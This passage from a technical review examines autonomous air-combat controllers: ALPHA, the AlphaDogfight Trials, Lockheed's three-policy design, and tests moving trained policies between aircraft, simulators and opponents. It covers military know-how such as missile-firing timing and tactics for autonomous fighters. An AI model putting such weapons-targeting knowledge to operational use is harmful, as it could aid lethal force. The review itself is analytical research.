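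Ernest and Cohen call AFSIM an "extreme-fidelity" environment but state that their aircraft models did not copy any specific system. AFSIM was more demanding than the AlphaDogfight simulator in that it gave ALPHA sensor data with noise and possible failures, and withheld the number of opponents. A controller tuned on imperfect data is more likely to cope with a real radar, but only if the real errors resemble the simulated ones.

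In the four-against-two mission, the blue pair started 54 nautical miles from ALPHA's four red aircraft. All six aircraft had the same mechanical performance, but each red aircraft carried four missiles, while each blue aircraft carried eight, four long-range and four short-range. ALPHA's most common opening was a pincer. Its northern and southern aircraft climbed and approached from wide angles while the middle pair stayed back. The northern aircraft then fired a missile that was unlikely to hit but forced the blue aircraft to turn away, and the southern aircraft fired two missiles into their escape route.

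The pincer depends on when the first missile is fired. If it is fired too early, the blue aircraft can escape another way, and if it is fired too late, the northern aircraft has already flown too far into the range of the blue side's longer-range missiles. The time window between too early and too late depends on the speed and range of the simulated weapons, so the pincer might fail against missiles with different ranges even if every aircraft flew as before.

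In another run, the blue aircraft fired first and disrupted the pincer. ALPHA's aircraft evaded, kept their distance and waited for the blue side to use up its missiles or overextend itself. They then destroyed both opponents without loss. ALPHA could therefore win in more than one way, at least from this starting position.

ALPHA adjusts its defensiveness factors as well as its firing range during a mission if its first estimate of the enemy's missiles proves wrong. This could partly correct the error in the invented case, but ALPHA would presumably have to face some of the new missiles before it could detect the difference. The other rules, thresholds and formations stay as EVE left them. Psibernetix planned to add a continuously updated three-dimensional model of each enemy weapon's reach, which would have moved more of this knowledge out of the fixed rules.

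### The matches with Gene Lee

Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, played against ALPHA in the simulator. He had taught air combat and spent much of his career directing fighters from the ground or a radar plane, though he had also flown in fighter cockpits. He easily beat the Air Force's older controller. He never scored a kill in repeated attempts against the mature version of ALPHA, and its aircraft shot him down every time. He called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen.

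This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Ernest and Cohen don't say how many matches were flown, and they leave formal results to later publications. ALPHA normally had more aircraft. Lee had also worked with Psibernetix on ALPHA's tactics and is one of the paper's six authors. When the first version of ALPHA fought a copy of itself, both sides tended to take heavy losses, so Lee's advice probably accounts for some of the improvement.

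Twelve fighter pilots later flew with and against ALPHA, according to a conference talk by Ernest that Air & Space Forces Magazine covered. ALPHA's aircraft could pull only 1.9 g, which at 200 metres per second allows a turn of roughly 5 degrees a second. They were also 200 knots slower than the pilots' aircraft, had shorter-range missiles and had no radar plane. ALPHA still won numerous fights, both with four aircraft against two and with two against two. These results suggest that ALPHA didn't need better aircraft or greater numbers to win, but Ernest told the audience, "This is not reality." The magazine does not report how many losses ALPHA had or whether EVE retuned it for the slower aircraft.

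Ernest and Cohen claim that fuzzy control of this kind is "robust to uncertainties and randomness" and "adaptable to changing scenarios". Ernest's description of ALPHA to WVXU as a controller "for a very specific problem" can also be true, because the paper's claim is mainly about the method and ALPHA is one product of it. Ernest and Cohen think the method would also suit naval operations, robotic surgery and cyber security. Each new problem would get its own tree and its own training. They list different aircraft, weapons and sensors among ALPHA's possible future developments, but report no test of a frozen ALPHA outside AFSIM.

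They also stress that engineers can translate the fuzzy rules into formal logic and have software check them against safety requirements for all starting conditions at once, which is an advantage over a neural network. The check can prove that ALPHA will obey a given rule, such as never firing in a certain situation, but not that 24 miles is the right effective range, because that depends on the missile.

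### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before paying for flights in real aircraft, DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight at all. Eight teams took part: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They started in September 2019 and had less than a year. At the first event that November, the programs struggled just to fly the aircraft. By January, the best ones were making moves that pilots recognised.

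Every fight was between two identical F-16s in JSBSim, with the simplified gun and exact state information described earlier. The organisers also supplied practice opponents, which *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) ranks by difficulty. The easiest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, while the hardest had learned by self-play.

The finals took place on 18–20 August 2020. On the last day, the top four teams met in matches of 20 fights. Heron, a small company, beat Aurora 17 kills to 2, and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 to 2. Heron then won the final 16 to 4 and went on to face a human pilot.

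Heron had trained its controller, Falco, for about five weeks against a league of 102 other programs. These had different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft, so a trick that worked against only one of them earned little reward. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, also credited smooth control, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the finals. Falco issued commands about ten times a second, while many competitors issued them fifty times a second. To damage an opponent, a controller had to keep its aircraft's nose within one degree of the target, or about 52 feet to either side at the maximum range of 3,000 feet. When both aircraft pointed at each other, Falco gained its lead during the fractions of a second when the nose of Lockheed's aircraft drifted out of line.

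Heron chose not to have Falco learn a model that predicts what happens next because, Bell said, if such a model is bad, "your agent's going to end up worse". The same risk applies to the simulator Falco trained in.

### Lockheed Martin's three policies

Lockheed's controller, PHANG-MAN, consisted of three low-level policies and a selector that chose between them ten times a second. Pope and colleagues trained each low-level policy with its own reward:

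- **Control Zone** tried to settle behind the opponent, in the region where he can do little to shake off a pursuer.
- **Aggressive Shooter** attacked from any direction, including head-on, and preferred the most damaging close-range shots even if they exposed it to a counter-attack.
- **Conservative Shooter** also attacked from any direction, but valued a long-range shot as highly as a close one and worked harder to avoid being hit.

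Each of the three could fight a whole duel alone and took up to a month to train. Pope and colleagues then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week, with a reward close to the contest's scoring.

They tested thirteen versions, each in 100 fights against each of three opponents. The table adds up the results for five of them.

| Version | Policies available to the selector | Main change | Wins | Losses | Difference |
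|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early Control Zone, Conservative | Starting point | 157 | 105 | +52 |
| 6 | Later Control Zone, Aggressive | Random variation in starting positions | 169 | 74 | +95 |
| 7 | All three | New reward for the selector | 181 | 70 | +111 |
| 9b | All three | Inputs and outputs cut to fewer decimals | 191 | 57 | +134 |
| 10 | All three | Selector rewarded only for gun results | 150 | 59 | +91 |

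Lockheed entered version 9b. The overall improvement from version 1 is too large to be luck, but most of the steps between versions are less certain. Version 9a, which was the same as 9b except that its selector trained for one day less, scored +116. If the 300 fights were independent, chance would typically move the gap between two versions by about 20, so the gap between 9a and 9b, or between 6 and 7, may be due to chance. Several versions also changed more than one thing at once. The fall to +91 in version 10 is clearer and suggests that the selector still needed guidance on aiming and altitude.

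The selector seemed to help, since version 9b beat two of its own component policies, the Conservative Shooter by 62 fights to 26 and the Aggressive Shooter by 65 to 16. The only other opponent in the comparison was version 1. No version faced a different aircraft, noisy positions or another simulator, so the experiments show which design worked best in this simulator but not which would still work outside it.

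Lockheed's PHANG-MAN lost the final, and changing one number after training may have been enough to give it the wrong tactics, even in the same simulator with the same F-16. Its three policies met few gun shots in training because fights ended soon after the first hit, so the team gave the aircraft ten times their normal health when training the two shooters, to give them more practice. In the final, health was back to normal. PHANG-MAN landed 7 per cent more shots than Falco but fired from further away, and it tended to break off inside 800 feet to prepare for a next pass that usually never came. Pope and colleagues suspect that training with extra health taught it to value future position over immediate damage. They also blame the fact that it had no information about its opponent's remaining health.

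### Two scores of 5–0

Falco's human opponent, who used only his call sign, "Banger", had flown F-16s for more than 2,000 hours and graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. They fought five times from neutral starting positions at various altitudes. Falco won all five fights in about ten minutes, and Banger never got a valid shot. Falco won the early fights by shooting him nearly head-on at or soon after the merge, the point where the two aircraft pass each other.

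In the fifth fight Banger manoeuvred sharply out of Falco's plane of motion, survived the first passes and took the fight down to the altitude floor. The floor was a good place to look for a weakness, because earlier versions of Heron's program had flown into it in almost half of their defensive situations, though Heron had spent the last months of the project removing that fault. Both aircraft circled at 9 g near the floor until Falco won again. By then the result depended on which of two identical aircraft could turn its nose faster, and therefore heavily on how JSBSim models an F-16 at its limits.

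Lockheed's controller also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, in a separate match during the same event. Pope and colleagues, who do not name the pilot, attribute the wins to shots from head-on and from the side, and to exploiting the pilot's mistakes. Most reports of "the AI that won 5–0" refer to Heron's public match against Banger. Heron's controller beat Lockheed's 16 to 4 in the final, yet both scored 5–0 against a human expert, so those scores do not show which controller was better. Five fights are also a very small sample for estimating a win rate.

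### What the pilots objected to

Pilots complained mainly about the head-on shots. US training rules forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other and limit the angles from which they may fire. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that both aircraft had "routinely" broken these limits. Banger thought that the rules had formed his habits and that Falco had exploited them. He accepted that an enemy would not follow training rules, and said that in a real war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him.

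A better objection is that the simulated shot was too easy. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a serving US Navy pilot explains that a pilot firing a real gun has to judge range, plane of motion and lead (how far ahead of a moving target to aim) all at once, and has about three seconds to do it in a head-on pass. A real shell takes most of a second to cover 3,000 feet, and a fighter crossing its path can move more than 100 metres in that time. The AlphaDogfight gun needed no lead, so controllers only had to point the nose at the target.

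The rules also left out collisions. Pope and colleagues list gun damage and the altitude floor as the only ways to lose, so a controller could fly straight at its opponent without risking a loss by collision. A policy trained under these rules would learn that head-on attacks are low-risk, which is true in the simulator, but human pilots have good reason to avoid them.

Falco also had perfect knowledge of Banger's movements. The organisers tried to compensate by giving Banger a virtual-reality headset that displayed range, closing speed and relative altitude. It drew the enemy aircraft larger than it would really appear, pointed to it when it was out of view and flashed red when he was under fire. But Banger still had to read these displays while flying, whereas the numbers went straight into Falco's network. The Navy pilot wrote that supplying an AI with equally good data in a real fight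 was "not a small undertaking and still a bit in the future". DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest, also list perfect state information among its unrealistic features.

Banger probably lost some of the view and feel of a real cockpit by wearing a headset, but the lack of g-forces helped him. The Navy pilot recalled holding 9 g in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds and then going home for a nap. Banger flew the long fifth fight without that strain, so a real fight might have favoured the machine more in this respect.

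In principle, Banger also had the advantage of being able to adapt, because he could change his tactics between fights while the rules froze the programs during the event. But ten minutes gave him little time to do so. He was also fighting outside his training environment, and his habits from real F-16s hurt him in a simulator with an unfamiliar gun and harmless collisions. Falco had only ever flown in that simulator, so its tactics would have been the ones poorly suited to a fight in real aircraft.

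The Navy pilot was still impressed. Besides the shooting, he noticed how efficiently Falco managed its speed and height and how well it held hard turns. These skills depend less on the simplified gun, but they still depend on the flight dynamics model.

### How much follows from a win

A win in the training simulator shows that the controller has found a way to beat that opponent under those rules, and that it can compute its moves fast enough. Before 2020 it was not obvious that a learning program could do this with direct control of a simulated F-16, and eight teams made rapid progress in under a year. A loss would also have been informative, because a controller that can't win with perfect data and familiar physics has little chance in a real aircraft. DARPA used the contest to screen controllers before planned trials on small drones, then an L-39 jet trainer and finally an F-16, according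 to the slides in Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*.

The same slides call it "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an opponent who has it. That may turn out to be true, but the match doesn't establish it. The simulated gun, the exact positions and the harmless collisions all favoured the tactic that won most of Falco's fights, and the score doesn't show how many Falco would have won without these advantages.

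The ranking of the controllers could change too. Pope and colleagues report that when PHANG-MAN survived the first head-on exchange with Falco, it usually gained the better position and kept it. They argue that it would therefore make a more trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters and head-on attacks are not feasible. They had an interest in saying so because PHANG-MAN had lost to Falco, but the argument is reasonable and easy to test. Engineers could make collisions fatal, have the gun fire simulated shells, and rerun the final with both controllers unchanged.

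## Moving a controller to other aircraft models, simulators and scenarios

In a test published in August 2026, Sun and Tan trained a policy on the simulated F-16 in BVR Sim, froze it, and had it fly four other fighters. It won 45.5 per cent of its fights in those aircraft when each had an inner loop tuned to it, and 13.2 per cent when all four used the F-16's inner loop.

### Five aircraft in BVR Sim

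All the fights were one-on-one against a fixed rule-based opponent. Sun and Tan compared two policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO-F16 trained only on the F-16, while PPO-All trained on the F-16, F-15, F/A-18, F-22 and F-4N. Each frozen policy then flew 960 fights in each aircraft with that aircraft's own inner-loop settings, and 960 more with the F-16's settings. The table gives the percentage of fights won. Rule A is a hand-written controller.

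| Controller | Inner-loop settings | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N | Mean without F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-F16 | Each aircraft's own | 52.8 | 47.4 | 22.0 | 80.1 | 32.5 | 45.5 |
| PPO-F16 | F-16's | 53.1 | 24.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 26.0 | 13.2 |
| PPO-All | Each aircraft's own | 65.9 | 52.9 | 33.5 | 77.1 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| PPO-All | F-16's | 65.6 | 35.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 | 20.4 |
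| Rule A | Not stated | 31.9 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 44.3 | 8.8 | 17.1 |

The two inner-loop conditions are identical for the F-16, so the F-16 column shows how much the scores vary by chance. The repeated scores there differ by about 0.3 percentage points or less. Most other differences in the table are far too large to come from chance in individual fights.

The F-16's settings turned the F-22 from the best aircraft in the table into the worst. PPO-F16 won 80.1 per cent of its fights in a properly tuned F-22 and none in an F-22 with the F-16's settings. Unfamiliarity can't explain this, because PPO-All had trained on the F-22 and did almost as badly. The aircraft itself can't either, because Rule A and both policies had their highest scores in the F-22 when it was properly tuned. The remaining explanation is the inner loop, whose settings determine how far the control surfaces move in response to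 an error in, say, heading, much like the gain k in the pursuit equation. The wrong settings can make an aircraft swing more and more widely or respond too weakly to manoeuvre. Sun and Tan say only that the F-22 and F/A-18 respond very differently from the aircraft the F-16's settings were designed for. They report only wins, so it is unclear whether the F-22 crashed, flew aimlessly or was shot down by missiles.

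An unsuitable inner loop doesn't always hurt performance much. The F-4N, a much older design than the F-16, lost only 6 points under PPO-F16 and 2 under PPO-All.

The form of the tactical commands probably helps a policy transfer to a new aircraft. The policy can command a heading change of up to 45 degrees every 0.4 seconds, but an aircraft turning at 20 degrees a second covers only 8 degrees in that time. A large command to the right therefore works as "turn hard right". At the next step the policy observes how far the aircraft has turned and issues another command, so an aircraft that turns more slowly gets the same command more times.

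### How much of the 45.5 per cent is transfer?

PPO-F16 won far more often in the F-22 than in the F-16 it had trained on. This isn't evidence that it flew the F-22 more skilfully, because a better aircraft wins more fights whoever flies it. The F-22 may also have had a better radar, because BVR Sim takes radar settings from the aircraft's specification where available. The average win rate therefore depends heavily on which aircraft Sun and Tan included, and falls from 45.5 to 34.0 per cent without the F-22. They don't say which aircraft the opponent flew, so we can't tell which matches were fair.

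Rule A provides a rough baseline for comparing aircraft, because its rules stay the same while the aircraft changes. PPO-F16 scored higher than Rule A in every aircraft with a tuned inner loop, by 21 points in the F-16 and by an average of 28 points in the other four, so it kept its lead over a hand-written controller outside the F-16. But Rule A's performance is erratic. Its lowest score was 3.8 per cent, in the F-15, where PPO-F16 won 47.4 per cent. Either the rules suit the F-15 unusually badly or the policy suits it unusually well, and scores from one rule-based controller aren't enough to determine which.

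A better comparison would be with a specialist policy trained only on the aircraft being tested, but Sun and Tan trained none. PPO-F16 won 22 per cent of its fights in the F/A-18. If an F/A-18 specialist could win only 25 per cent, almost everything useful had carried over, but if it could win 70 per cent, most of it had been lost.

PPO-All is the nearest substitute, and it did better than PPO-F16 by an average of 7 points in the four aircraft that PPO-F16 had never flown. Unfamiliarity with those aircraft is probably not the main reason, because the gap should then have been smallest in the F-16, the only aircraft PPO-F16 had flown, and PPO-All did better there by 13 points. PPO-All may just be a better policy, perhaps because varied training made it try more tactics or because its training run was luckier. The F-16 result also means that PPO-F16 was some way short of the best possible F-16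 specialist.

The surviving records can't settle this, because Sun and Tan recovered only the aggregate scores of an old experiment, not the individual fights. They accept that it can't support a comparison between training methods. Some of the scores also can't be simple counts out of 960. For example, the PPO-All score of 0.34 per cent in the F-22 would be 3.3 wins. This doesn't cast doubt on the difference between 80 per cent and zero, but it is a reason not to rely on gaps of a few percentage points.

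Much of the simulator also stayed the same. All five aircraft are JSBSim models running in one program with one kind of missile code. When the policy issues a fire command, the simulator checks whether the radar is tracking an enemy and chooses the target and weapon. Sun and Tan conclude that frozen tactical commands can remain useful in several JSBSim aircraft, but they say they have not shown a policy that works in every aircraft.

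### Rescaling a policy

Engineers can also rescale the policy's inputs and outputs for each aircraft, instead of using an inner loop to mask the differences between aircraft. In the homicidal chauffeur game, for example, only two ratios matter: the capture radius divided by the car's turning radius, and the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. A driving policy for a car with a turning radius of 8 metres and a capture radius of 1 metre will also work for one where these are 80 metres and 10 metres, if engineers divide every distance in its input by ten and adjust the timing to match.

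*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (2025) gives a general method for rescaling a policy to suit another system. It relies on Buckingham's theorem, which allows any equation in physics to be rewritten in terms of ratios without units. If all the ratios match, the two systems are "dynamically similar" and the rescaled policy transfers without retraining. If some don't match, the rescaled policy may no longer be the best one, but it generally beats an unscaled copy and is a good starting point for retraining. The researchers confirmed this in physical experiments and left more complex systems to future work.

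Rescaling would be hard to apply to fighters. An F-22 and an F-16 have different ratios of thrust to weight and of lift to drag, so a change of scale can't fully account for the differences between them. Even if two aircraft had identical ratios, their missile ranges would have to scale by the same factor as their turning circles. Rescaling might still remove part of the difference with little effort, and it would be simple to try on PPO-F16.

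### Why controllers rarely change simulators

It is hard to find a published test of an air-combat controller that was trained in one simulator, then frozen and scored in another. Pierron and Lahire list a single physics simulator for each of the 22 studies in their table. One of those studies used DCS (Digital Combat Simulator), a commercial flight simulator, for both training and testing. ALPHA's developers also reported no test outside AFSIM.

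This is partly due to secrecy, as only six of the 22 studies released their code. Dantas and colleagues wanted to compare their policy with earlier beyond-visual-range controllers but couldn't, because those controllers run in other, mostly closed simulators.

Open simulators don't fit together easily either. Sun and Tan compare the interface of BVR Sim with those of three others:

- BVR Gym accepts commands for heading, altitude and throttle, and fires missiles automatically.
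- LAG (Light Aircraft Game) accepts coarse changes of altitude, heading and speed, with three to five options for each, plus a decision to fire in its missile tasks.
- B-ACE accepts heading, flight level, load factor and a decision to fire.

A policy trained in BVR Gym has no output for firing, so it could not fight in B-ACE unless somebody wrote that part of the controller. The inputs don't match either. LAG describes a duel with 15 or 21 numbers, B-ACE with 22, and BVR Sim with 40 for each aircraft or missile. Anyone moving a policy between these programs has to write code to convert the inputs and outputs, and a bad score might come from that code rather than from the policy.

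In *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, the Norwegian researchers Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) argue that most air-combat controllers suit only the simulator in which they learned and are therefore unsuitable for the simulators that train pilots. Their system, LEAD, connects a learning program to a simulator through an international standard for linking simulations, so a user can replace the simulator and keep the policy. The policy commands a height, a speed and a course, much like the inputs that commercial military simulators take. LEAD's own simulator ignores gravity and air pressure, and represents an aircraft's limits by capping its acceleration and rate of rotation. These simplifications let it simulate 1,290 hours of flight in a little over four hours. The researchers planned to teach policies the basics there and then move them to more detailed simulators.

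In the published experiment, Strand and colleagues flew their controller only in LEAD's own simulator and used a commercial one just to display the aircraft. A wingman learned to hold a position relative to a leader that flew straight at a constant height. In 7,597 of 9,000 test flights (84 per cent), the wingman got within 250 metres of its assigned position within ten minutes. After training, they let the policy act ten times as often and, in some informal tests, made the leader turn, which it had never done in training. The wingman still kept formation most of the time. In their later survey, Gorton and colleagues describe transferring controllers from learning environments to military simulators as a challenge.

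In the LEAD experiment, about half of the training runs produced a wingman that seemed to have learned nothing, even with the same settings. If combat training in BVR Sim varies even roughly as much, the 13-point gap between PPO-All and PPO-F16 in the F-16 could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

### Two Dutch simulators

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre made more progress in moving whole controllers. In *Effective Behaviour Modelling for Computer Generated Forces* (2019), Van Oijen, Toubman and Poppinga ran the same fighter-pilot behaviours in two simulators. One was the Fighter 4-Ship, a research simulator for training pilots, in which the commercial program STAGE supplies the opponents. The other was a laboratory system for studying tactics and missiles, with flight and missile models in Matlab Simulink.

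Software between the controller and the two simulators let the controller observe and command the same things in both. The researchers built the engagement behaviour twice, once as hand-written rules and once with a learning method called dynamic scripting. They report that both simulators could use the behaviours, but they did not evaluate them quantitatively, so the experiment doesn't show whether tactics that won in one simulator also won in the other.

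In dynamic scripting, people write a library of rules, such as when to fire or how to evade a missile, and the program learns which of them to use. Before each fight, the program assembles a script from the library, favouring rules with higher weights. It then raises or lowers the weights of the rules it used, depending on the result. In his doctoral thesis, *Calculated Moves* (2020), Toubman studied the method mostly in a lightweight simulator called LWACS, then prepared controllers to fight human pilots in the Fighter 4-Ship. For this, he wrote a new program to run dynamic scripting inside STAGE and trained new controllers there instead of reusing his earlier weights.

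Toubman also had to change the method itself for STAGE. His preferred reward had improved final performance by 12.6 per cent in his earlier experiments, but he couldn't get it to work correctly in STAGE, so he used 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The scripts also behaved erratically in preliminary tests. An aircraft attacking one opponent while under attack from another could switch back and forth between attack and defence as the opponents moved slightly. Toubman notes that this may work quite well in automated fights, but it looks nothing like the way a human pilot behaves. He therefore changed the algorithm to produce finite-state machines, programs that stay in one mode, such as attack, until a set condition moves them to another.

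### Simulator swaps outside air combat

One of the clearest comparisons came from a simulator bug. The policy in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* worked in real flights after training in a simulator that confused acceleration measured relative to the ground with acceleration measured relative to the turning aircraft. The bug was found only after those flights. It added a false acceleration that opposed every turn, equal to the turn rate multiplied by the speed. In a steady turn, this is as large as the real sideways acceleration.

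The developers fixed the simulator but kept the old policy so that their results would remain comparable. The policy still worked in the corrected simulator, although the simulation lemma's bound permits almost any loss of performance for an error this large. It did better on every measure in the faulty simulator, where it had been trained. We would expect this if training fits a policy to its simulator, including the bugs, because the faulty simulator was less accurate and had no other advantage.

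Some drone and aircraft researchers now test policies in a different simulator from the one used for training. *E2E-Fly* (2026), a training system for quadrotors, takes policies trained in the VisFly simulator and runs them unchanged in another, AirSim, before real flights. This checks whether a policy relies on peculiarities of VisFly without risking an aircraft. A pass is useful only to the extent that the two simulators have different errors. If both leave out the same delay, the policy will pass without being tested on that delay until it flies on a real aircraft.

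*FALCON-S* (2026), a simulator for aircraft that fly very close to the surface, combines both kinds of check. Its developers connected a controller tuned in their simulator to an aircraft in X-Plane, a commercial simulator whose equations they couldn't inspect. They also compared their physics directly with JSBSim's by flying the same aircraft in both without control inputs. The two agreed well until the developers switched on ground effect, the change in lift and drag near the surface, which the JSBSim model lacks. At a height of one metre, the correlation between the two airspeeds then fell to 0.948. Correlation measures only how similar the shapes of the two airspeed curves are, so the speeds themselves could differ even when it is high. A flight without control inputs also can't reveal errors in how the aircraft responds to its controls, which can matter a lot, as the F-22 in BVR Sim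 shows.

### From one opponent to two

Toubman moved controllers, with their trained weights, from two-against-one fights to two-against-two fights. The simulator, LWACS, and the aircraft stayed the same.

Toubman first trained a pair of red aircraft against a single blue opponent in a mix of three situations, which he called basic, close range and evasive. Over 150 fights, the pair's win rate rose from 41 to about 64 per cent. He then copied its rules and learned weights to a new red pair, which faced two opponents. Another new pair started with the same rules but without the learned weights. Both new pairs kept learning for 150 fights, and he repeated the whole process 150 times for each of four scenarios. Three were two-opponent versions of the earlier situations. In the fourth, "lead-trail", one blue aircraft approached with its wingman close behind, a tactic the original pair had never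 met.

| Measure | Weights | Basic | Close range | Evasive | Lead-trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in first fight (%) | Transferred | 82.0 | 74.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| | New | 55.6 | 61.6 | 25.2 | 45.7 |
| Wins in last 30 fights (%) | Transferred | 81.9 | 73.4 | 55.3 | 49.8 |
| | New | 73.1 | 65.2 | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| Fights until wins outnumber losses | Transferred | 10.4 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 21.6 |
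| | New | 12.1 | 12.9 | 35.9 | 42.4 |

Toubman counted the last measure over a moving window of ten fights, so about 10 is the lowest possible value.

The first fight tests the frozen controller. In the three familiar situations, the transferred weights raised the win rate by 12 to 26 percentage points. Against the new tactic, the hand-written rules alone did just as well: the weights raised the win rate by 0.3 points, far smaller than the differences chance alone could produce with 150 repetitions.

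The transferred weights still helped the pair learn. With them, the pair needed about half as many fights in lead-trail before its wins outnumbered its losses, and it finished 4 points ahead. Toubman found from the weights that the lead aircraft strongly favoured turning 180 degrees away from an incoming missile, while the pair had not settled on which aircraft should fire. He suspects that this evasive habit and a general preference for some of the firing rules were enough to give learning a good start.

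Adding an opponent did not always make the fight harder. In the basic scenario, the transferred pair won 82 per cent of its first fights against two aircraft, while the original pair was winning 64 per cent against one at the end of its training. The comparison is loose, because the original training mixed three situations. Toubman suggests that the second aircraft may have been an easy target. Difficulty therefore also depends on how the opponents behave, and the number of aircraft is a poor measure of how far a controller has moved from its training.

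### Unfamiliar opponents

A policy can fail against a new opponent even if the physics and the number of players stay the same. The clearest numbers come from air hockey, a much simpler contest than air combat. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained one agent only against a fixed baseline player and another with self-play as well. Over 20 matches, the first agent beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, a much higher score than the self-play agent got against it. But the first agent lost to the self-play agent by an average of 14.3 to 0.7.

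The researchers had expected both agents to cope with new opponents, because they practised in randomised sequences generated by a learned model of the game. But the sequences didn't include enough different ways of playing to help the first agent. The results also show that ranking two policies by their scores against a familiar opponent can put them in the wrong order. The size of this effect may differ in air combat, but PPO-F16, PPO-All and Rule A were all scored against a single rule-based opponent, so a different opponent could change their order too. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drone pursuit, also warns that training against scripted opponents often leads to overfitting.

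Self-play is only a partial remedy. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a policy that trains against its latest copy can adapt to that one opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. For example, a policy might learn to break left, then switch to breaking right when its opponent learns to counter this. Once the opponent has adapted to the switch, breaking left works again, and the two can repeat the cycle without improving. Fictitious self-play discourages such cycles by training against a mixture of all earlier versions, but it wastes time on versions that are much too weak or too strong. Prioritised fictitious self-play selects the more challenging versions more often.

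*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) applies a similar idea to BVR team fights, with a changing pool of opponents that starts with a rule-based expert. A controller trained against a varied pool should meet fewer unfamiliar tactics later, but measuring the benefit requires opponents that were never in the pool. The AlphaDogfight finals came close to this test, because each team's frozen controller fought programs built by other teams. The winner, Heron's Falco, had trained against a large and varied league, so varied training can at least produce a policy that beats strong opponents it hadn't trained against in the same simulator.

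Toubman tested eight types of frozen controller against human opponents in the Fighter 4-Ship. Four had trained in STAGE for 40 fights against one scripted enemy formation and 40 against another, and professionals had written the other four by hand. Dutch F-16 pilots, in teams of four, fought all eight types without knowing which was which. Five weapons instructors then watched recordings and rated the red aircraft's behaviour on nine points.

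The ratings of the learned and hand-written controllers were statistically equivalent on six points, including realism of flight and apparent intelligence. The learned controllers were rated higher on two: how often they came within threatening range and how often they reacted to the reach of the pilots' weapons. The comparison was inconclusive on whether the pilots could fire without being threatened. The learned controllers evidently did not fail badly against people, but Toubman measured their value as training opponents and did not publish how often they won. They also benefited from the professionals' work, because he built their rules from the hand-written controllers and small variations on them.

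### Which layer carries over

In BVR Sim, tuning the inner loop raised the win rate much more than changing the policy did. Averaged over the four aircraft that PPO-F16 had not flown, a tuned inner loop added 32 percentage points to the win rate of either policy. Replacing PPO-F16 with PPO-All added 7 points, whichever inner-loop settings the aircraft used. These results support the prediction that tactical commands can make a policy less sensitive to differences in control response. An engineer moving a BVR policy to a new aircraft should therefore tune the inner loop before spending weeks on retraining.

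The same theory predicts that a change in missiles will degrade a tactical policy's performance more, but none of these experiments changed the missiles while keeping the policy frozen. The change could be large. In simulation, Sun and Tan fired the same missile from 16 nautical miles at an F-16 flying straight, first with simple guidance and then with guidance that made the missile climb on the way. The flight time fell from 36 to 28 seconds, and the missile's speed at the target rose from Mach 1.35 to Mach 1.71. A target flying at 250 metres per second covers 2 kilometres in those 8 seconds. A policy that had learned from the slower missile when to fire and when to turn away would mistime both, and no inner loop would correct the timing.

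In the two experiments, learned tactics carried over less well to new opponents than to new aircraft. PPO-F16 kept its lead over Rule A in aircraft it had never flown, whereas Toubman's learned weights gave no immediate advantage against a tactic that was absent from training. The experiments used different methods and simulators, so the contrast is only suggestive. It makes sense, though, because a new aircraft with a suitable inner loop still carries out the policy's commands, but those commands may be the wrong ones against a new opponent.

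A controller with a tuned inner loop still depends partly on its simulator. Sun and Tan could tune their inner loop to the F-22 because they had a complete software model of the aircraft and could fly it as often as they liked. For a real aircraft, engineers need measurements of how it responds. They can collect these in ordinary flight, without an opponent or a missile, so the inner loop is the easier part of the controller to adapt.

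## Flights of small aircraft, and which transfer methods worked

Small drones are the cheapest way to find out whether a controller still works in real flight. A team can fly many engagements in a day, and a crash destroys a model aircraft instead of a fighter and perhaps killing its pilot. University teams also tend to publish their aircraft's measurements, their code and their failures, which armed forces rarely do. Some have run ablations, in which they fly the same task with and without one part of their transfer method to see how much that part contributed.

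### Two early dogfights

MIT had a computer dogfighting with real aircraft by 2008. *Real-time maneuvering decisions for autonomous air combat* (McGrew, 2008) described a dynamic-programming policy that flew very small aircraft in RAVEN, an indoor test area. McGrew and colleagues published the method in a journal two years later. To approximate the table of values that dynamic programming uses, the program worked in repeated rounds. In each round, it took situations from simulated fights, estimated the value of each from its best next move and the previous round's values, and fitted a formula to the results. The formula used measures of the situation, called features, that the team had designed. During a real flight, the controller tried the available moves in short simulations, called rollouts, and chose the one with the best outcome.

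This controller therefore used its model in flight for every decision. If the model was slightly wrong, each prediction was slightly wrong, but errors had little time to build up because each new prediction started from the aircraft's measured position.

The fight was much simpler than a real one. Both aircraft flew level at a fixed speed, so the policy never had to trade height for speed, which is a large part of real dogfighting. The learning aircraft also had a slight performance advantage, so the two were not so evenly matched that a tiny error could change who won. In simulation, the policy could handle opponents that started in strong or weak positions, and it learned to exploit an opponent's habits. The flights showed that the method was fast enough for real aircraft and that a simple model could be good enough for a fight this simple.

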